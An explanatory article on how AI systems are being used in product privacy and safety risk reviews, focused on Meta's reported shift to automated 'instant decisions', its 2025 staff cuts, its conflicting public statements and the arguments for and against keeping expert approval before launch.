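# AI systems in safety and privacy reviews, and the risks of reducing human review

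## What a safety or privacy review does and which parts can be automated

A risk review is a check a company makes before launching a product, to find ways the launch could harm people's privacy, safety or security and to set conditions the launch must meet. Large technology companies run many of these reviews. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*.

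Until recently, people did almost all of this work at Meta, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Companies now use software for parts of the work, some of which is built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. An AI reviewer is an LLM-based system that identifies risks, sets requirements or approves projects. What a company loses by using one depends on which part of the review the system takes over, so it helps to look first at how people do a review.

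### One feature, reviewed by people

A hypothetical messaging app holds location data because users can send friends their live position. The product team (the engineers and managers who build a feature and want to launch it) proposes using the same data to suggest new contacts. If two phones have often been in the same place at the same time, each owner would see the other under "People you may know".

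The team begins by recording on an intake form what the feature does, whose data it uses, and when it should launch. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start.

Next the team describes the data flows, from collection to deletion. Each phone sends its position every few minutes, a server stores the positions, an overnight job compares them, and the app shows the resulting names to other users. Describing the flows reveals that the server keeps positions for 90 days though the comparison uses only the last 14, a flaw that the intake form did not show.

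Next, an expert reviewer from outside the product team, whose job is to assess risk, looks for possible harm. *How do we do a DPIA?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists harms including identity theft, discrimination, physical harm and loss of control over one's data. The reviewer considers a woman who has left a violent partner. Both parents still wait outside their child's school, sometimes on the same day, so the app could suggest her new account to him. Patients at a clinic could learn each other's names. The app could suggest children to an adult who spends time near a playground. Somebody could also break into the server and copy the location log.

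The reviewer rates each risk by likelihood and severity. Under the ICO guidance, a risk may count as high if there is any significant possibility of very serious harm, or a high probability of minor harm to many people. The risk from a violent partner may affect only one user in 100,000, but in an app with 100 million users, that is a thousand people.

Reviewers turn these risks into requirements. Users must switch the feature on themselves, in line with advice from the TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety staff, to keep location sharing off by default. The app must exclude minors, ignore meetings at schools, clinics and shelters, never suggest someone who has blocked the user or whom the user has blocked, and delete recorded locations after 14 days.

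Somebody then has to decide what must change before launch. In an account from before the automation, Meta said a group of experts in law, policy, engineering and security made this decision. If they could not agree, the case went to a central leadership review and, if necessary, to the chief executive. In a further step called implementation review, the company verified before launch that engineers had built what the reviewers and the team had agreed. In the invented case, this check turns up a backup copy that the deletion job skips, which delays the launch by a week.

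### The privacy impact assessment

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a written analysis of a system's privacy risks and the measures against them. EU law calls its version a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a detailed model of the document from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. The board adopted the template for consultation on 10 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June. It plans for national authorities to adopt the final version as their own template or keep their templates compatible with it.

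In the first half, the organisation describes and justifies its use of personal data. For each item of data, it records the purpose, why the item is needed, who receives it and how long it is kept. It also maps how the data moves from collection to deletion and states a legal basis. It then argues that its use of the data is necessary, meaning nothing less intrusive would do, and proportionate, meaning the benefits justify the effect on people. A project can fail at this stage, before anyone has discussed safeguards. For example, the messaging app could suggest contacts from users' address books without using location data, so the team would have to explain why that is not good enough.

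The template has one table for threats that come from the processing as designed and another for threats from malfunctions, accidents and attacks. The stolen position log belongs in the second table, and the violent partner belongs in the first. In his case the code works as intended, so a reviewer who looks only for faults will miss the threat. The organisation scores its risks before any additional measures (inherent risk) and again after them (residual risk). According to a note in the template, a very severe impact can make a risk unacceptable however rarely the event occurs.

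Near the end, the document includes the advice of the data protection officer, who must be able to work independently of the project, and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data are involved. It closes with one of four outcomes: the organisation abandons the processing, consults the regulator, approves the processing, or approves it with conditions. The contact feature would be approved on the condition that it meets its requirements.

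In practice, the privacy analysis in a privacy impact assessment (PIA) is often hard to separate from the description of the system. For *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 499 PIAs from five US federal agencies and could cleanly separate the two in only 73.

### Privacy reviews and safety reviews

In a privacy review, an expert checks what data the company collects, what it uses them for, and who sees them. A safety reviewer considers how users might harm one another with the new feature. Meta has used "integrity" for a related category that, according to Allyn and Bond, covers things like violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Security reviews, which deal with break-ins and leaks, overlap with both privacy and safety reviews.

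Safety reviewers have their own warning signs. The TSPA counts private messaging as a source of safety risk and calls features inherently riskier if children can use them or if they lead to real-world contact. The contact feature has all three properties. *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends working through known abuse techniques, simulating an adversary and considering at-risk groups. It also suggests repeating the review at stages from the business case through to maintenance after launch. Industry guidance from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP) includes naming a team or manager accountable for acting on the safety feedback.

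Safety and privacy reviews can conflict. Deleting location data after 14 days protects privacy, but it also removes evidence that the company's investigators might want when a user reports a stalker a month later. Completing a privacy impact assessment doesn't settle that conflict, so someone has to weigh the privacy benefit against the lost evidence.

### Five degrees of automation

Software can enter this process at five points, and a company can automate any of them without the others.

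A model can draft the intake form from the design documents and code, and it can look for precedents. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes an assistant at WhatsApp into which developers paste a project description or a link to code. The system searches a database for earlier reviews with similar meaning, and one of Meta's Llama language models summarises which ones apply and what evidence the team can reuse. For the contact feature, it might well retrieve the approved review of live location sharing. But that approval covered people who chose to show a friend where they were, while the new feature draws conclusions about people who made no such choice. The database also holds only approved reviews, so a similar project that reviewers had turned down would presumably not come up.

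**Suggesting risks.** The system proposes risks and a person decides which to keep. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of such a tool, a plain template and one that also offered LLM suggestions on request. Each version was used by half of 24 practitioners who build AI products and have no privacy expertise, and 13 privacy experts judged the resulting assessments. The experts found the work good in both groups, but the practitioners with the LLM identified risks that were more relevant, severe, correct and clearly described, and their countermeasures fitted those risks better. These ratings cover the risks that people wrote down, not how many they overlooked. For the contact feature, a list that included "unwanted contact from a former partner" would help a reviewer who had not thought of that risk, but a list that omitted it might reassure her.

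The system sorts projects, sending some to an expert reviewer and giving others an automated decision. If the form for the contact feature reads "uses precise location, users include minors", the system sends the feature to a person. The same feature could pass as routine if the form read "improves suggestions using existing signals", which is also true.

When the decision is automated, the product team answers a questionnaire and receives an outcome, with requirements, that no person has examined for that case. At Meta, according to a slide that Allyn and Bond obtained, most teams get an "instant decision" and then verify for themselves that they have met the requirements. If the contact feature took this route, nobody outside the product team would read about it before launch.

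**Monitoring after launch.** Software checks whether the running product still meets the review's requirements. If, six months after launch, an engineer extends storage from 14 days to 60 to improve the suggestions, the software sends an alert. This only covers requirements set in the earlier steps, so if no reviewer required the app to ignore women's shelters, the software won't check whether it does.

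### What "90% automated" can mean

According to internal Meta documents reported by NPR, up to 90% of risk assessments would soon be automated. This is the best-known figure in the field, but it is nearly meaningless on its own. For 1,000 reviews, it could mean any of the following.

| What the software does | What "90%" would mean in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| Fills in forms | Software drafts 900 forms; people decide all 1,000 cases |
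| Suggests risks | Reviewers start 900 cases from a machine-written list; people decide all 1,000 |
| Sorts cases | Software picks the route for 900 cases; people may still decide most of them |
| Issues the decision | 900 projects get an outcome without a person having examined them |
| Monitors after launch | Software watches 900 launched features; nothing changes before launch |

The "instant decision" slide suggests that the fourth row applies. Even then, 90% is a share of cases, and cases differ greatly in what can go wrong. A company would lose very little by automating review of 900 button colour changes and sending the other 100 projects to experts. But if the 900 include the contact feature, the company has removed the step that would have identified the risk from a violent partner.

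### Rules, model judgement and technical controls

After the NPR report, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that "AI is not making risk decisions" at the company, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That can be true even if no person examines most cases, because an automated decision does not have to come from a language model.

An automated review decision can come from fixed rules, such as "If a feature uses precise location, users must switch it on themselves." A rule like this gives the same result each time for the same questionnaire answers, and anyone can read it and object to it. Meta has embedded hundreds of such reusable requirements in its review system, including one that the company must delete user data within a set period when a user requests it. Rules fail when the team answers the questionnaire wrongly, and they don't cover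 cases that their authors did not foresee. Meta says that when its requirements may not cover a new kind of product, it takes the critical decisions to senior experts and then turns their decisions into further requirements.

A language model can work on free text, so it could read the phrase "existing signals" in the design document, find in the code that the signals are location data, and raise the issue even if nobody had ticked the location box. But the company loses some predictability, because the model may answer differently when the team words its description differently. There is also no single rule that a critic could point to and correct.

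Most practical designs will probably mix the two. For example, people may write every requirement a team can receive, while a model reads the project description and picks the rules that apply. The model then makes the important choice, which is whether the location rule comes up at all. Whether that counts as "making a risk decision" depends partly on how the phrase is defined.

Technical controls, by contrast, enforce a restriction in the code that handles the data. Meta's "policy zones", for instance, restrict data to allowed purposes across its infrastructure. If someone had marked the messaging app's positions as usable for live sharing only, the overnight comparison job would fail when it tried to read them, regardless of what the form said. Lee and colleagues draw on an older distinction in software engineering between privacy by policy, which relies on notices and consent, and privacy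 by architecture, which limits what the product can collect and process. A technical control is usually the firmer safeguard, but someone must first decide what the data may be used for.

### Counting missed risks and false alarms

Researchers judge an AI reviewer by comparing its list of risks with a list from experts. Suppose a panel finds ten real risks in the contact feature. The AI reviewer reports eight risks, and six of those are on the panel's list. The four risks it missed are false negatives. The two it reported that are not on the panel's list are false alarms, or false positives.

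Recall is the share of real risks that the review finds, here 6/10 = 0.60. Precision is the share of reported risks that are real, 6/8 = 0.75. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Researchers prefer to combine precision and recall using the harmonic mean, called F1, rather than the ordinary average, because F1 stays low if either number is low. For example, if a program listed the same 100 stock risks for every project, the list might include all ten of a project's real risks. Its recall would then be 1.0 and its precision 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 would be 0.18.

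F1 weighs false alarms and missed risks equally, which is a drawback in a risk review. A false alarm takes up perhaps half an hour of a reviewer's time, while a missed risk may reach every user of the app. An AI reviewer with precision 0.60 and recall 0.75 would have the same F1 as the one above but miss fewer risks, so most companies should prefer it. F1 also gives every risk the same weight, whether it is the violent partner or a vaguely worded notice. And because the experts' list is the standard, a real risk that the AI flags but the experts overlooked counts as a false alarm.

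Zheng and colleagues scored five models in this way against the privacy risks that agency staff had documented in the 73 usable PIAs, allowing each model up to ten risks per document. The best, GPT-5.4 mini with an instruction to reason step by step, reached a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.40. The F1 is slightly lower than those two figures would give because the researchers calculated it for each document and then averaged the results. To estimate how much generic privacy language could contribute to a score, they also scored each document against the risks from a different, randomly chosen PIA. This comparison produced an F1 of just under 0.19, nearly half the best model's score.

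## How Meta and other companies automated their product risk reviews

Meta now uses AI throughout its reviews, but the account Protti published in March 2026 contains no recall or precision figures. Outsiders have to work out what the system does from leaked documents, statements to journalists and Meta's own posts.

These sources mostly agree on the procedure but conflict over who decides an ordinary case. Part of the confusion comes from two changes Meta made at about the same time. Software began doing the first assessment of most projects, and product teams replaced privacy teams in making the final decision about which privacy risks were acceptable.

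### From waiting for approval to an "instant decision"

Before 2025, Meta could not send users an update until human risk assessors approved it, according to Allyn and Bond's NPR report. Executives said these reviews slowed launches, according to an earlier article in The Information, *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*. The Information had seen an internal post announcing that privacy teams would have less authority to delay a product. Product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release, a change that did not require AI.

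In March 2025 Protti wrote on Workplace, Meta's internal communications tool, that the company was "empowering product teams". Allyn and Bond report that he aimed to "simplify decision-making" by automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90% of cases, so the 90% figure covers both changes. A current employee told the reporters that the rollout sped up through April and May, and NPR published its account of the documents on 31 May.

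According to the slide that Allyn and Bond obtained, the new process begins with a questionnaire about the project. In most cases the product team then receives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. The team builds the safeguards, itself checks that it has met the requirements, and launches. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those where the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and Allyn and Bond write that product teams now decide whether a project gets it.

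Under the old process, an expert would have read the proposal for the hypothetical messaging app's contact feature. Under the new one, the app's engineers would have to notice that using location data to work out who knows whom is a new kind of risk, and then ask for a review that might delay their own launch. If they didn't, they would get whatever requirements their questionnaire answers produced. They would also have to discover for themselves that the deletion job skips the backup copy.

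It is unclear how much the system's "decision" settles. Allyn and Bond summarise the change as an AI-powered system approving most updates, but they describe its output as a list of risks and requirements. That resembles a conditional approval in which the applicant confirms that it has met the conditions. Allyn and Bond do not report whether the system can refuse a project outright.

According to the reporters, the system would handle most approvals of product changes such as critical updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and new rules for how users may share content. Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, integrity and risks to young people.

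According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep responsibility for decisions and oversight covering products and user data in the European Union. Allyn and Bond conclude that EU users could be somewhat insulated from the changes. But the announcement, as they report it, doesn't establish that a person in the Irish office examines every case, since that office could use the same questionnaire and software.

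### Meta's replies in June 2025

Meta's first response did not address the documents, or confirm or deny the details of NPR's reporting. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes the company's statement to the magazine Fortune, which published it on 2 June. A spokesperson said technology added consistency and predictability to "low-risk decisions", while people assessed "novel or complex issues".

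Four days later, a group of British campaigners, experts and civil society organisations wrote to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Their letter, Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), said Meta intended to use automation in sensitive areas, although Allyn and Bond, whose reporting it drew on, had written only that Meta was considering it. On 9 June Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk, as Figueiredo reported in *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions* (2025). Ofcom said it was reviewing the group's concerns.

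In a LinkedIn post that month, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, described an internal tool that flags which legal and policy requirements apply to a product, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. He said the tool saved experts time and was not used in decisions about risk. Speaking to the IAPP, he complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR but confirmed both the questionnaire and the instant decision.

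Sherman said Meta had looked at its reviewers' decisions and worked out which parts it could write down in advance. A system would then apply those parts, so staff no longer had to remember them. He gave a hypothetical example in which a new product is checked against deletion rules written by people, then goes to a final human review. The process that Allyn and Bond describe for most projects does not include that final review.

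He also said the process would apply first to privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and later to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright. So within weeks of the NPR report, a senior Meta official had publicly confirmed that automation would reach several of the areas NPR had called sensitive. The remaining dispute was over which projects in those areas would get an automated decision. Sherman said the company was automating assessments that needed no "nuanced discussion", and that people would handle any issue the automated review flagged, as well as areas the automation did not cover.

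That safeguard works only if the system detects the risk. If no rule connects location data with violent former partners, the system won't flag that risk in the contact feature, and nobody will send the feature to an expert because of it.

### The staff cuts of October 2025

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Protti explained the decision in an internal memo obtained by the news site Business Insider. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes him as saying that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process. He wrote that technology could now handle many routine risk decisions, so the company needed fewer roles in some areas. A Meta spokesperson, Thomas Richards, confirmed the cuts and said they reflected the programme's maturity.

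Protti did not say how many employees were let go. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) took its figure from the New York Times. CPO Magazine, relying on the same newspaper, makes the weaker claim that Meta was dismissing at least 100 people or moving them to other jobs. It also wrongly dates the memo to 29 October, since Shibu had quoted from it on 23 October.

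The cuts affected three groups: Product Risk Program Manager, Shared Services, and Global Security & Privacy. According to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, Meta would merge Global Security & Privacy with its regulatory readiness work and the data protection officer's team. The press reports of the memo do not cover how Meta would protect the officer's independence in the merged group.

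The cuts are good evidence that Meta wanted fewer people in its risk organisation, but weaker evidence about the role of AI. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, published on the corporate compliance website Radical Compliance, notes that the published passages of the memo mention automation but not AI. It suggests that Meta may instead have been late in standardising work that staff had been doing by hand. Meta's revenue grew from $85.9 billion in 2020 to $164.5 billion in 2024, and over those years the company hired heavily, laid people off and hired again. Without the total number of compliance employees, nobody can tell whether 100 was a small or large share of them.

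Radical Compliance adds that the affected teams seem to be the ones responsible for complying with Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Mathur-Ashton's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta disputed the FTC's oversight of that settlement, telling a judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over it.

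### The public account of March 2026

In the summer of 2025 Meta's officials stressed how little AI decided, but by March 2026 Protti was describing a company-wide programme with AI "at its core". The programme covers tens of thousands of reviews a year, which is consistent with Meta's figure of 1,800 a month, or 21,600 a year.

He lists several jobs for the system. It fills in documents before the review starts and tells teams early which requirements apply to them. It scans product proposals for problems and gaps in the code, and suggests fixes while engineers are still writing. It also tracks changes in data protection law around the world. In most cases, he writes, AI does "a first pass", while experts check it for accuracy, provide ongoing oversight and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact problems.

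Some of this goes beyond the process on the 2025 slide. If a system that reads code can reliably find what a vague questionnaire answer leaves out, the review depends less on the team's honesty and attention. Protti gives no example of a risk the system caught this way and doesn't say how often it catches them.

He also leaves out the points on which the 2025 documents were most specific: what share of projects receive an automated decision, whether product teams still verify their own compliance, and who has the authority to stop a launch.

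### Which statements can be reconciled

| Date | What Meta or its officials said | Kind of source | Who handles an ordinary case, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Automated reviews and more say for product teams in 90% of cases | Protti, reported by Allyn and Bond | Software and the product team |
| May 2025 | An "instant decision" in most cases | Internal slide, reported by Allyn and Bond | Software sets requirements, and the product team checks them |
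| June 2025 | Automation only for "low-risk decisions" | Company statement to journalists | Software, if the risk is low |
| June 2025 | "AI is not making risk decisions" | Sherman, speaking to the IAPP | People, through rules they wrote in advance |
| October 2025 | Technology handles many routine decisions | Leaked memo, reported by Shibu | Software |
| March 2026 | AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check | Public post by Protti | Software, then an expert in some form |

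"Up to 90%" and "low-risk decisions" fit together if about nine in ten projects are low-risk. At 1,800 reviews a month, that would leave 180 for people. It is quite possible, since many changes to an app are trivial, but none of these statements includes a breakdown of projects by level of risk. "Up to" also sets a ceiling, so the real share may be lower. (A second 90% has since entered the news. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) concerns the checking of posts and advertisements, which is a separate activity from risk review.)

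The list of sensitive areas does not by itself contradict the promise to automate only low-risk decisions, because a sensitive area can include low-risk changes. For example, a clearer label on a parental control page falls under youth protection but is probably harmless, so automating that decision would carry little risk. Letting software also decide the serious cases in that area would contradict the promise.

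Sherman's denial is also compatible with most of the leaked material, because of the change in authority that The Information reported. If the product team has the final say, neither AI nor an expert reviewer makes the decision. The denial addresses the concern that AI approves products, but a project could still launch with no review except by its own builders and a piece of software.

Protti's October memo is also consistent with the denial if the "technology" that handles routine decisions consists of fixed rules, but less so if a language model chooses which rules apply. By March 2026, Protti was saying that AI did the first pass in most cases. The denial can still be true in the narrow sense that AI does not give the final approval.

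The statement about low-risk decisions is harder to reconcile with the slide. The two reasons for manual review that Allyn and Bond cite from it are new risks and a request from the product team. But a familiar risk can still be serious. Suppose the messaging app extends live location sharing to 13-year-olds. The company has reviewed location sharing many times, so the risk is not new, but an adult could use the feature to follow a child. If Meta automates only low-risk decisions, a person should review this project. Under the slide's criteria, though, it could receive an instant decision unless the product team requested a manual review.

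Meta's wording leaves the same gap. The spokesperson divided cases into those that are low-risk and those that are "novel or complex", but a dangerous feature that is familiar and simple fits neither group. NPR quoted the phrase as "novel and complex", which would narrow the second group further. On Sherman's account, the software may also flag serious cases for people to review, which could close the gap. In that case, the reported practice of letting product teams decide whether to request a manual review is only part of the sorting process. Meta would have to publish its sorting criteria to settle this.

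Having experts "double-check" is also in tension with making manual work "the fallback", because if a person checks every project before launch, manual work is still part of the default. Protti may mean that experts check a sample. That would agree with what Meta told Allyn and Bond in 2025, that it audits automated decisions on projects that people have not assessed. Some projects would then reach users without any expert having seen them. Alternatively, he may use "manual processes" only for paperwork such as intake forms. He also presents the fallback as a goal, so it may not describe current practice.

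We can't tell from cost which reading is right. If 1,620 projects a month got an automated first pass and an expert spent half an hour on each, the expert reviews would take 810 hours a month, the work of five to six full-time employees, which Meta could easily afford. At four hours each, they would take more than 40 employees, and automation would save less.

The claim that automation leaves human review in place has held up least well. In June 2025, according to the IAPP, Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. Four months later, Protti gave the move away from manual reviews as the reason for cutting jobs. The two statements are consistent only if the people who left did work other than judging risk, such as coordinating projects or processing forms. Some of the team names are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence of what the teams' members did.

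### Claims of accuracy without figures

Protti wrote in the October memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". In March 2026 he again credited the programme with greater accuracy and "dramatically better outcomes". Both claims require comparing the error rates of the old and new reviews, but he gives neither rate.

Meta presumably has some of the data, because it says it audits automated decisions. If it re-examined 200 of the 1,620 automated decisions in a month and found four that were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, or about 32 wrong decisions a month. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, or 9 to 82 decisions. To interpret this result, an outsider would also need to know how Meta chose the 200 cases, who examined them and how serious the four errors were. Meta's statements about the audits, as NPR and Protti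 present them, include none of this information.

Measuring "compliance outcomes" can also miss risks, because a product can comply with every requirement and still carry a risk that none of them covers. An accuracy figure would therefore have to show how often the review set the right requirements, as well as how often teams met them.

### PrivacyLib enforces decisions already made

Meta has published more engineering detail about software that enforces data-access rules after somebody has set them. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 27 October 2026) describes a shared code library that runs inside the programs Meta's services use to read and process data. According to Radical Compliance, Meta had cited improved technical controls of this general kind as one reason for the job cuts a year earlier.

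Before PrivacyLib, Meta's engineers had to build each new privacy requirement separately into each data system, which could take months. Now they connect each system to the library once and write each new requirement as a module that every connected system can use. The library performs billions of checks a second. Engineers simulate changes before rolling them out, because a faulty rule could block legitimate work across the company.

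Some modules, such as policy zones, can block access and could stop the messaging app's overnight comparison job. Others only observe. Privacy Probes, for example, records accesses so that Meta can map where data flows, but it would let the comparison job run. A system covered by PrivacyLib may therefore have protection against misuse or only a record of it.

Nagabhairava and colleagues also adapted the library to AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. Engineers can usually work out in advance what data an ordinary overnight job will read, but an agent may choose its tools and data as it runs. On the paths that Meta supports, each of the agent's requests now carries information about its session, so PrivacyLib can link the accesses to one another and block those that the rules forbid.

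All this automation is much less controversial than the instant decision. Nagabhairava and colleagues frame the problem as proving that data go only where Meta allows, which assumes that someone has already decided where that is. If the product team decides that location records may be used to suggest contacts, PrivacyLib will allow the job to run every night, and the app will show the woman's new account to her former partner. Some requirements also concern screen design rather than data access, such as a rule that users must switch the feature on themselves, and a check on database requests won't enforce them.

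### Other companies

Protti writes that the shift is under way across the industry, meaning that companies are extending their privacy programmes to cover several kinds of risk together. He doesn't name any of these companies, and a company can combine its privacy and safety reviews while leaving every decision to people. The WhatsApp assistant that searches for earlier privacy reviews is documented and related to Meta's main system, but Meta also owns WhatsApp.

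News reports have often mentioned Meta's plans alongside automation at other companies. Burleigh mentions Klarna, a payments company that uses AI for marketing and customer service, and Duolingo, a language-learning company that planned to stop using contractors for work AI could do. CPO Magazine adds job cuts at Microsoft and Google, and customer support cuts at Salesforce. As the two outlets describe them, none of these examples involves software that checks a product for possible harm before launch. They are evidence that companies want to save labour, but they don't show that other companies have made the same change as Meta, or what Google or Microsoft lets an AI reviewer decide.

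## Three positions on how much of a review to automate

The dispute over automated reviews is mostly about how to review ordinary projects, those that nobody has singled out as dangerous. Meta's officials would let software handle them and save experts for unusual cases. Several former Meta employees, along with privacy and child safety campaigners, want an expert from outside the product team to approve each project before launch, as Meta required before 2025. Others would have software prepare each case for an expert to decide.

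For the hypothetical messaging app's contact feature, the practical difference is who can reject the proposal. If automated review is the default, the team gets its requirements from the system and may never speak to an expert. If expert approval is the default, an expert reads the proposal and can stop it. With AI assistance, the expert can still stop it but starts from a list of risks a model drafted.

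### Automate by default

Protti and Sherman have made the fullest public case for automation. Put together, their statements amount to this argument. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. Many of the questions have come up before, so experts can write the answers down in advance. Software applies a written answer the same way every time, while people forget things. Software can also apply the answers while engineers are still writing code, and track changes in the law that no person could follow. Experts then have more time for new problems. A company should therefore automate reviews by default and keep manual review as a fallback.

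Meta has too many reviews to give every project a long expert assessment, but a person might still be able to look at each one, because Meta chooses how many experts to employ. Meta's officials could reply that hiring more people wouldn't make reviews more consistent and might make them less so, since a hundred reviewers will probably disagree more often than ten.

Consistency is an advantage, but it means that a mistake in the rules affects every project. Suppose 20 reviewers share 1,800 reviews a month equally and one of them never asks about backup copies. Her omission affects about 90 projects, whereas the same omission in the written rules would affect all 1,800. But Meta can correct a rule for every later project at once, while it might never discover one reviewer's habit. Automation therefore makes some errors larger but easier to fix, and the harm they do depends largely on how soon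 somebody notices them. Neither official gives a figure for how often Meta's reviewers used to disagree.

The argument from early detection is stronger. If the tool that Protti describes warned the messaging app's engineers on the first day that their server would keep positions for 90 days, they could change one setting, whereas they might have to rebuild the storage if a reviewer found the problem a week before launch. But a company can scan code early and still have an expert approve the result, so early detection is a reason to use AI in reviews, not to let it decide their outcome.

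The same is true of changing laws. A person could hardly keep up with the hundreds of data protection laws that Protti mentions. A tool that does so finds legal requirements, but these may not cover the danger from a violent former partner.

Whether automation gives hard cases more attention depends on how many experts the company keeps. Wilkins's *Meta Tells Employees Their Jobs Are Being Automated* quotes the October 2025 memo on job cuts, which promised to free teams for "the most complex and high-impact challenges". Suppose 40 experts spend a fifth of their time on hard cases, the equivalent of eight people working on them full-time. If software takes over the routine cases and all 40 stay, hard cases get five times as much attention. If the company keeps only eight, hard cases get the same attention as before.

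Defenders of automation can also point to the failures of human review. Some of their best evidence comes from opponents at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. This was a content policy and not a launch review, but people with the relevant expertise had approved it, including legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist. A fair test would therefore compare automated review with the human review that companies actually had, including its failures. Radical Compliance, though sceptical about AI replacing compliance staff, finds it "very plausible" that Meta's processes were less robust when it was hiring and reorganising quickly.

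Faster reviews benefit users too, because a slow review delays safety features, such as a tool for blocking stalkers, as well as risky ones. But a former Meta employee told Allyn and Bond that moving faster might be "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinize new Meta products regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Fixing those problems after launch also takes time.

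Saving time does not show that the faster review is as good. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that in content moderation, the checking of users' posts, its newer AI systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. The figures come from Meta's own tests, and Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Even if the figures are right, they may not apply to risk review, because a risk reviewer has to predict how people will use a product that nobody has used yet, while a moderator judges a post that already exists.

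Meta has overestimated AI in other work. In the first half of 2026, it planned to give AI agents much of its employees' work and considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%. It abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not perform as well as expected, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The plan covered far more than risk reviews, so it is only weak evidence about them. Still, it is a reason to ask for measurements before accepting the company's expectations.

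Meta's officials also partly agree with their critics. Protti leaves the most complex issues to experts, and Sherman told the IAPP that flagged issues go to people. If an expert checked every project before launch and could block it, Meta would be close to the third position, in which AI only assists.

### Keep an expert's approval as the default

Defenders of expert approval argue that a review protects users when somebody who understands the risks can object and hold up the launch. Product teams usually lack that expertise, and their employer rewards them for launching. If they assess themselves, they will treat the assessment as a form to get through. Some of the worst harms are also new, so no form covers them. The defenders conclude that a company should wait for approval from an expert who has no stake in the launch.

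A former Meta executive told Allyn and Bond that launching faster with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" creates higher risks. A current employee close to the process said reviewers provide the human perspective on how things can go wrong. An expert who read that the contact feature "improves suggestions using existing signals" could ask which signals and, if they were location data, whom the suggestions might endanger.

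A language model can ask follow-up questions too, and a company could instruct one to argue against every project. It would be harder to give the model an expert's standing in the company. An engineer who dislikes the model's answer might reword the project description and try again, whereas an expert would remember the first version and could take the matter to a director. The company could partly make up for this by recording every attempt and making the model's refusals binding.

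Human opposition also fails if the people in charge ignore it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, largely disregarded staff who objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play. Staff made the kind of objection this position relies on, but it seems to have changed little.

Zvika Krieger was Meta's director of responsible innovation from 2020 to 2022, according to Fortune (2025). He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that privacy is not the focus of their job, and that Meta does not mainly evaluate them on it. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had "become box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

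This could happen without anyone lying. A team might learn that ticking "precise location" brings extra requirements, while describing the same data as "existing signals" doesn't. After a few launches, "existing signals" would become the usual description, and new colleagues would copy it.

Krieger speaks from experience, but he names no product in the published remarks and left Meta about three years before the current system began. Some evidence from outside the company supports his view. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, platforms assess the risks of their own services. Ofcom asked 11 platforms to revisit their assessments, according to Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025). This suggests that companies often assess themselves poorly, though it isn't evidence that automation makes the problem worse.

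The argument from incentives is against letting product teams decide, whether or not they use AI, because a team that assessed itself on paper would have the same reasons to play down a risk. A company could instead have its privacy department run the AI reviewer and give that department the power to block a launch, which would answer much of Krieger's objection. Meta automated its reviews and gave product teams more authority at about the same time, so its critics tend to treat the two changes as one.

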